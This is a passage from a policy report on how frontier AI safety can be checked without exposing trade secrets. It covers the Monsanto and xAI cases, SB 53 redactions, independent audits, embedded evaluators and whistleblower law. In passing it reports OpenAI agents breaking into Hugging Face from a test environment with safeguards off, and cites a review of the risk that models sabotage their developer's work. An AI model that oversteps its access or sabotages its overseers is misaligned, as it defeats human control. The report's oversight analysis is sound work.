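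The voluntary accord is not legally binding on the companies. It sets no penalties and leaves open whether to turn its steps into law later. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord was described as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

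A company that signed and then ignored the accord might still face claims that it had misled customers or investors. But it could withdraw openly, as four developers have already done with parts of their promises to pause. The accord is also unlikely to protect companies that agree to slow down, since it doesn't address pace and only Congress can change antitrust law. Gan notes that even the regular meetings planned under the accord, where companies will set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings.

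## Whether outsiders can check safety without exposing trade secrets

Secrecy and outside scrutiny conflict only when the information outsiders need is also valuable to rivals. In those cases, the law can require the company to publish the information, an independent inspector can examine it in confidence, or an employee can report it to the authorities.

### When publication takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The leading case on how this applies to trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides. It had to give this data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell the pesticides. In 1978, Congress allowed the agency to publish such data,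 and Monsanto sued.

The Court held that trade secrets can be property. Whether publishing them amounted to a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

- **Before 22 October 1972:** No law had promised secrecy, so publication took nothing.
- **From then until 30 September 1978:** The law had promised to keep trade secrets confidential, so publication could be a taking.
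- **After 30 September 1978:** Monsanto knew that the agency might publish the data and submitted it anyway, in return for permission to sell its products. Publication took nothing.

Even for the middle period, the Court did not block publication, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. The Court added in a footnote that a company loses a trade secret only if rivals gain an advantage, so sales lost because customers read about a product's harmful side effects do not count. By that reasoning, a robot maker could seldom claim that publishing its accident rate took its property, but it might be able to claim this if its control software were published.

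Later courts have sometimes protected companies that never received an explicit promise of secrecy. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Hattingh explains that the court thought Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally allowed it. The longer an industry keeps something secret, the harder it may become to require disclosure, so early rules for AI may have lasting effects.

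### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and how the developer cleaned it. Unlike California's law on frontier AI safety, the law has no exception for trade secrets.

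xAI sued three days before the law took effect. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that the sources and size of its datasets and its cleaning methods were all trade secrets. If rivals learned which sources they lacked, they could acquire them and catch up. Consumers, it argued, care how well a model performs and have little use for technical details about its data.

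xAI argued that forcing a company to publish a trade secret is like seizing land, because the property in a trade secret is the right to keep others out. It also argued that the law goes too far even if it counts only as a regulation. Courts judge that second claim by weighing the economic damage, the purpose of the law and the owner's reasonable expectations. xAI said it had begun work in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill, and could not have foreseen it.

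Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a summary of training data would reveal much. A developer with a new way to filter data can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published such summaries. The information is also somewhat relevant to safety, because it can help outsiders judge whether someone might have planted harmful data or whether a model had already seen its test questions. Hattingh accepts, though, that disclosure to a regulator might meet part of this need.

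The dates also weaken xAI's argument about expectations for its newer models. California's governor signed the bill in September 2024, and xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025. A company that gathered data for those models after the signing knew it would have to describe that data. xAI's argument is stronger for Grok-1, which it released in 2023, because the law applies to models going back to 2022 and a company can't undo a past release.

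On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. A company might hesitate to describe a secret for fear of exposing it, but courts can receive such evidence under seal.

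xAI came closer to winning on free speech. American courts treat a duty to publish information as compelled speech, and the outcome often depends on how strictly they review it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

- **Strict scrutiny:** The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Few laws survive.
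- **Intermediate scrutiny:** For commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- **The lenient standard:** A company can be made to publish factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells if this is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive.

Bernal applied the intermediate standard. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, partly because it was too early to tell whether California had asked for more than it needed. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026. In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 other groups and scholars compared the summary to an ingredient label and pointed out that the law doesn't require disclosure of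 datasets, algorithms or source code.

According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad free-speech ruling for the company on appeal could endanger the disclosure rules in three laws that deal more directly with safety: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A lawyer who helped write the supporting brief thought California would probably win.

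The safety laws are less vulnerable than AB 2013 to a property-rights challenge because they let companies withhold trade secrets, but they may be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit blocked a law requiring online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required businesses to give opinions. Whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe is also partly a judgment, unlike the size of a dataset. Legislators could reduce the risk of a free-speech challenge by asking for test results, the methods used and a record of incidents.

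### Who decides what to redact

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The EU's AI Act relies more on confidential reporting to officials.

| Law | Who decides what the public can't see? | Who can contest that? | What can the regulator see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, which must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can | The Act sets out no procedure, though the attorney general can sue over violations | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use; the developer must keep the unredacted text for five years |
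| RAISE Act, as drafted in 2025 | The developer, with a similar justification | The bill set out no procedure | State officials could ask for the unredacted text |
| EU AI Act | Mostly the developer, within official templates and guidance | The European Commission can demand more information and impose fines | Technical documents on request, and access to the model, including source code, for an official evaluation |

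New York amended its Act after the governor signed it, bringing it closer to California's law. In Europe, officials who receive trade secrets must keep them confidential. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice send full safety reports to the Commission, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where these would help others assess or reduce serious risks. European officials can therefore see much more than California officials, though the European public may see less than Californians do.

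Hattingh, writing about the American bills in 2025, argued that redactions could defeat the bills' purpose even if every company obeyed the rules. If a developer invented an efficient safety test that rivals could copy once they knew the basic idea, it could lawfully remove the whole description, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. Nobody had a clear duty to check doubtful claims either.

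Hattingh proposed requiring companies to publish a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk or how the company manages that risk. Hattingh also proposed that companies send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. Both proposals have precedents. A California statute already excludes some health and safety data from trade secret protection, and federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public ask the government to review a company's trade secret claim.

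Without such limits, an exemption may also restrict what legislators can do later. If the first AI laws always let companies withhold trade secrets, they can argue in ten years that they invested on that understanding, as Philip Morris did.

Early evidence from SB 53 does not suggest that redaction is the main obstacle to outside checks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex violated SB 53 and the company's own framework. It could do so because the framework and the model's safety report were public. The dispute was about what a published sentence meant. If a developer's commitments are vague, outsiders may struggle to check them even when nothing is redacted.

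xAI's experience also suggests that a company can publish a framework without giving away much. It told the court in the AB 2013 case that the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" it had posted on 30 December 2025 revealed no trade secrets. However, a document that says little would also reveal no secrets, so readers still need some way to check what lies behind it.

### Inspection in confidence

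Financial auditors face a similar problem. They read a company's private accounts and publish an opinion that investors can use without seeing every contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do the same for the safety and security of frontier AI. Their proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. The company and the auditor agree which claims and risks to examine. They use standard terms and disclose any financial ties, so that the company can't shop around for an easy auditor.
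2. The auditor gets access to secret material. A few members of the team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system might analyse files that no outsider may read.
3. The auditor tests the company's claims, chooses its own measures of success, and interviews staff. It also checks that the system it tested is the one people actually use.
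4. The company may correct factual errors but may not influence the conclusions.
5. The board and executives receive the full report, as regulators sometimes would. The public gets a shorter version that gives the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning and how much confidence the evidence supports.
6. The conclusions expire when the facts behind them change, for instance because the company gives the model new tools.

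Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop almost every attempt to get help with a biological weapon. An auditor makes 300 varied attempts, and none succeeds. If these were a fair sample of real attempts, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. The auditor could publish this result without revealing the prompts or how the filters work. But real attackers learn from their failures, so the published result should also state how skilled the testers were and how long they had.

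Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, auditors must see more secret information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Nobody yet knows how to audit at level 3 or 4, partly because finding hidden projects would require auditors to account for how the company uses its computing power.

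One of the first level 1 audits, by their count, was METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR could examine material missing from the public version. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but criticised parts of the argument. The review therefore gave readers an outside assessment that they could not have got from the redacted report or Anthropic's own assurance.

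An accurate audit can also mislead. A company may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a more powerful internal model with fewer restrictions, and an auditor who examined only the chatbot could truthfully give it a good report. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment with safeguards turned off, so an audit of the safeguards on its public products would have missed the danger. Another company might protect its chatbot well but leave its model weights open to theft. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole.

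Auditors who check only legal compliance would miss some risks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which Brundage and colleagues say audits should examine.

The biggest weakness is that the public has to trust the auditor. Auditors who depend on developers for fees and future access have a reason to be lenient, as New York's emissions testers did. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, new ways to pay for audits, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which should increase demand for auditors but won't by itself make them strict.

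### Sharing secrets with a limited group

Publication lets anyone ask the questions that a single auditor might miss. Morten, who described how regulators hesitate to publish safety information that contains secrets, proposes a middle course. An agency can release secrets to a limited group, such as academic researchers, who agree to use them only for research and accept penalties for passing them on. Medical researchers already work this way. Through a Yale University programme, scientists can apply to analyse data from Johnson & Johnson's clinical trials, including to check the company's conclusions.

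Giving more researchers access would probably uncover more faults, but it also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five recipients and 39% with fifty. A large group makes sense for incident records, which rivals can do little with. For model weights, a handful of people working on the developer's premises would be better.

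Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, want more openness but do not favour Hattingh's public interest exception. They argue that excluding areas of public interest from trade secret law would create uncertainty, cover too much and work badly. They would rather involve third parties in the process and have stewards who act for the public.

Giving a steward access to confidential files would address a weakness of the Waymo case, in which a court protected the company's permit file after hearing only from Waymo. A steward could have argued that some passages mattered to pedestrians without first publishing them. But someone would still have to settle disagreements between the steward and the company, so the proposal may need a fallback rule much like Hattingh's.

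### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators much closer access. In October, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six people from METR had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

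| Term | Anthropic's arrangement with METR | OpenAI's four arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Veto over reports | None | Evaluators publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | Not among the main announced terms | OpenAI can ask for one |

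Anthropic's arrangement gives one evaluator a broad view, but its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, with different skills, but an evaluator limited to an agreed scope may not learn what lies outside it.

Both companies can still redact what the public reads. Redacting the design of a monitoring system does little harm compared with redacting the fact that the system failed. Readers could tell these cases apart more easily if evaluators were always free to say whether a redaction had weakened their conclusions. Delays matter too, because developers replace their models so often that a report held back for two months may describe a model that most customers no longer use.

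Payment could also put pressure on evaluators. METR has said that it doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Not charging removes the most obvious incentive to please a developer, but METR still depends on the companies for access. Bank examiners don't have this problem, because a bank can't turn them away. Anthropic and OpenAI both invited their evaluators, and unless a law or binding contract prevents it, either company could end the arrangement after a report it disliked.

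### What employees may reveal

Employees often know about a hazard before any auditor arrives, but they usually sign confidentiality agreements. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects employees and contractors from liability under American trade secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. They can also include the secret in a lawsuit if they file it under seal. Employers must mention this rule in their confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from the worker who signed.

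The immunity leaves large gaps where safety is concerned. An engineer who thinks a robot is dangerous but legal has no violation to report, and few laws yet set specific limits for humanoid robots or AI models. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or independent researchers. It also protects people only from liability for revealing the secret, so they need other laws to protect them from being fired.

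A dispute at OpenAI in 2024 showed that a company can discourage criticism without relying on trade secret law. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at the company, refused to sign, though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. It also released most former employees from the promise.

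In July 2024, the Washington Post reported another complaint, in which whistleblowers alleged to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

In the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and the public, as long as the staff protected trade secrets. Much of what a worried employee would want to say meets that condition. For example, an employee can reveal that managers cut a test from six weeks to one and still keep secret how the test works.

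SB 53 adopted part of this idea. It forbids frontier developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This protection applies even if the danger doesn't involve a violation of the law, which fills one gap in the federal immunity. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

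California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, does protect people who go public when they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or after the authorities have failed to act in time.
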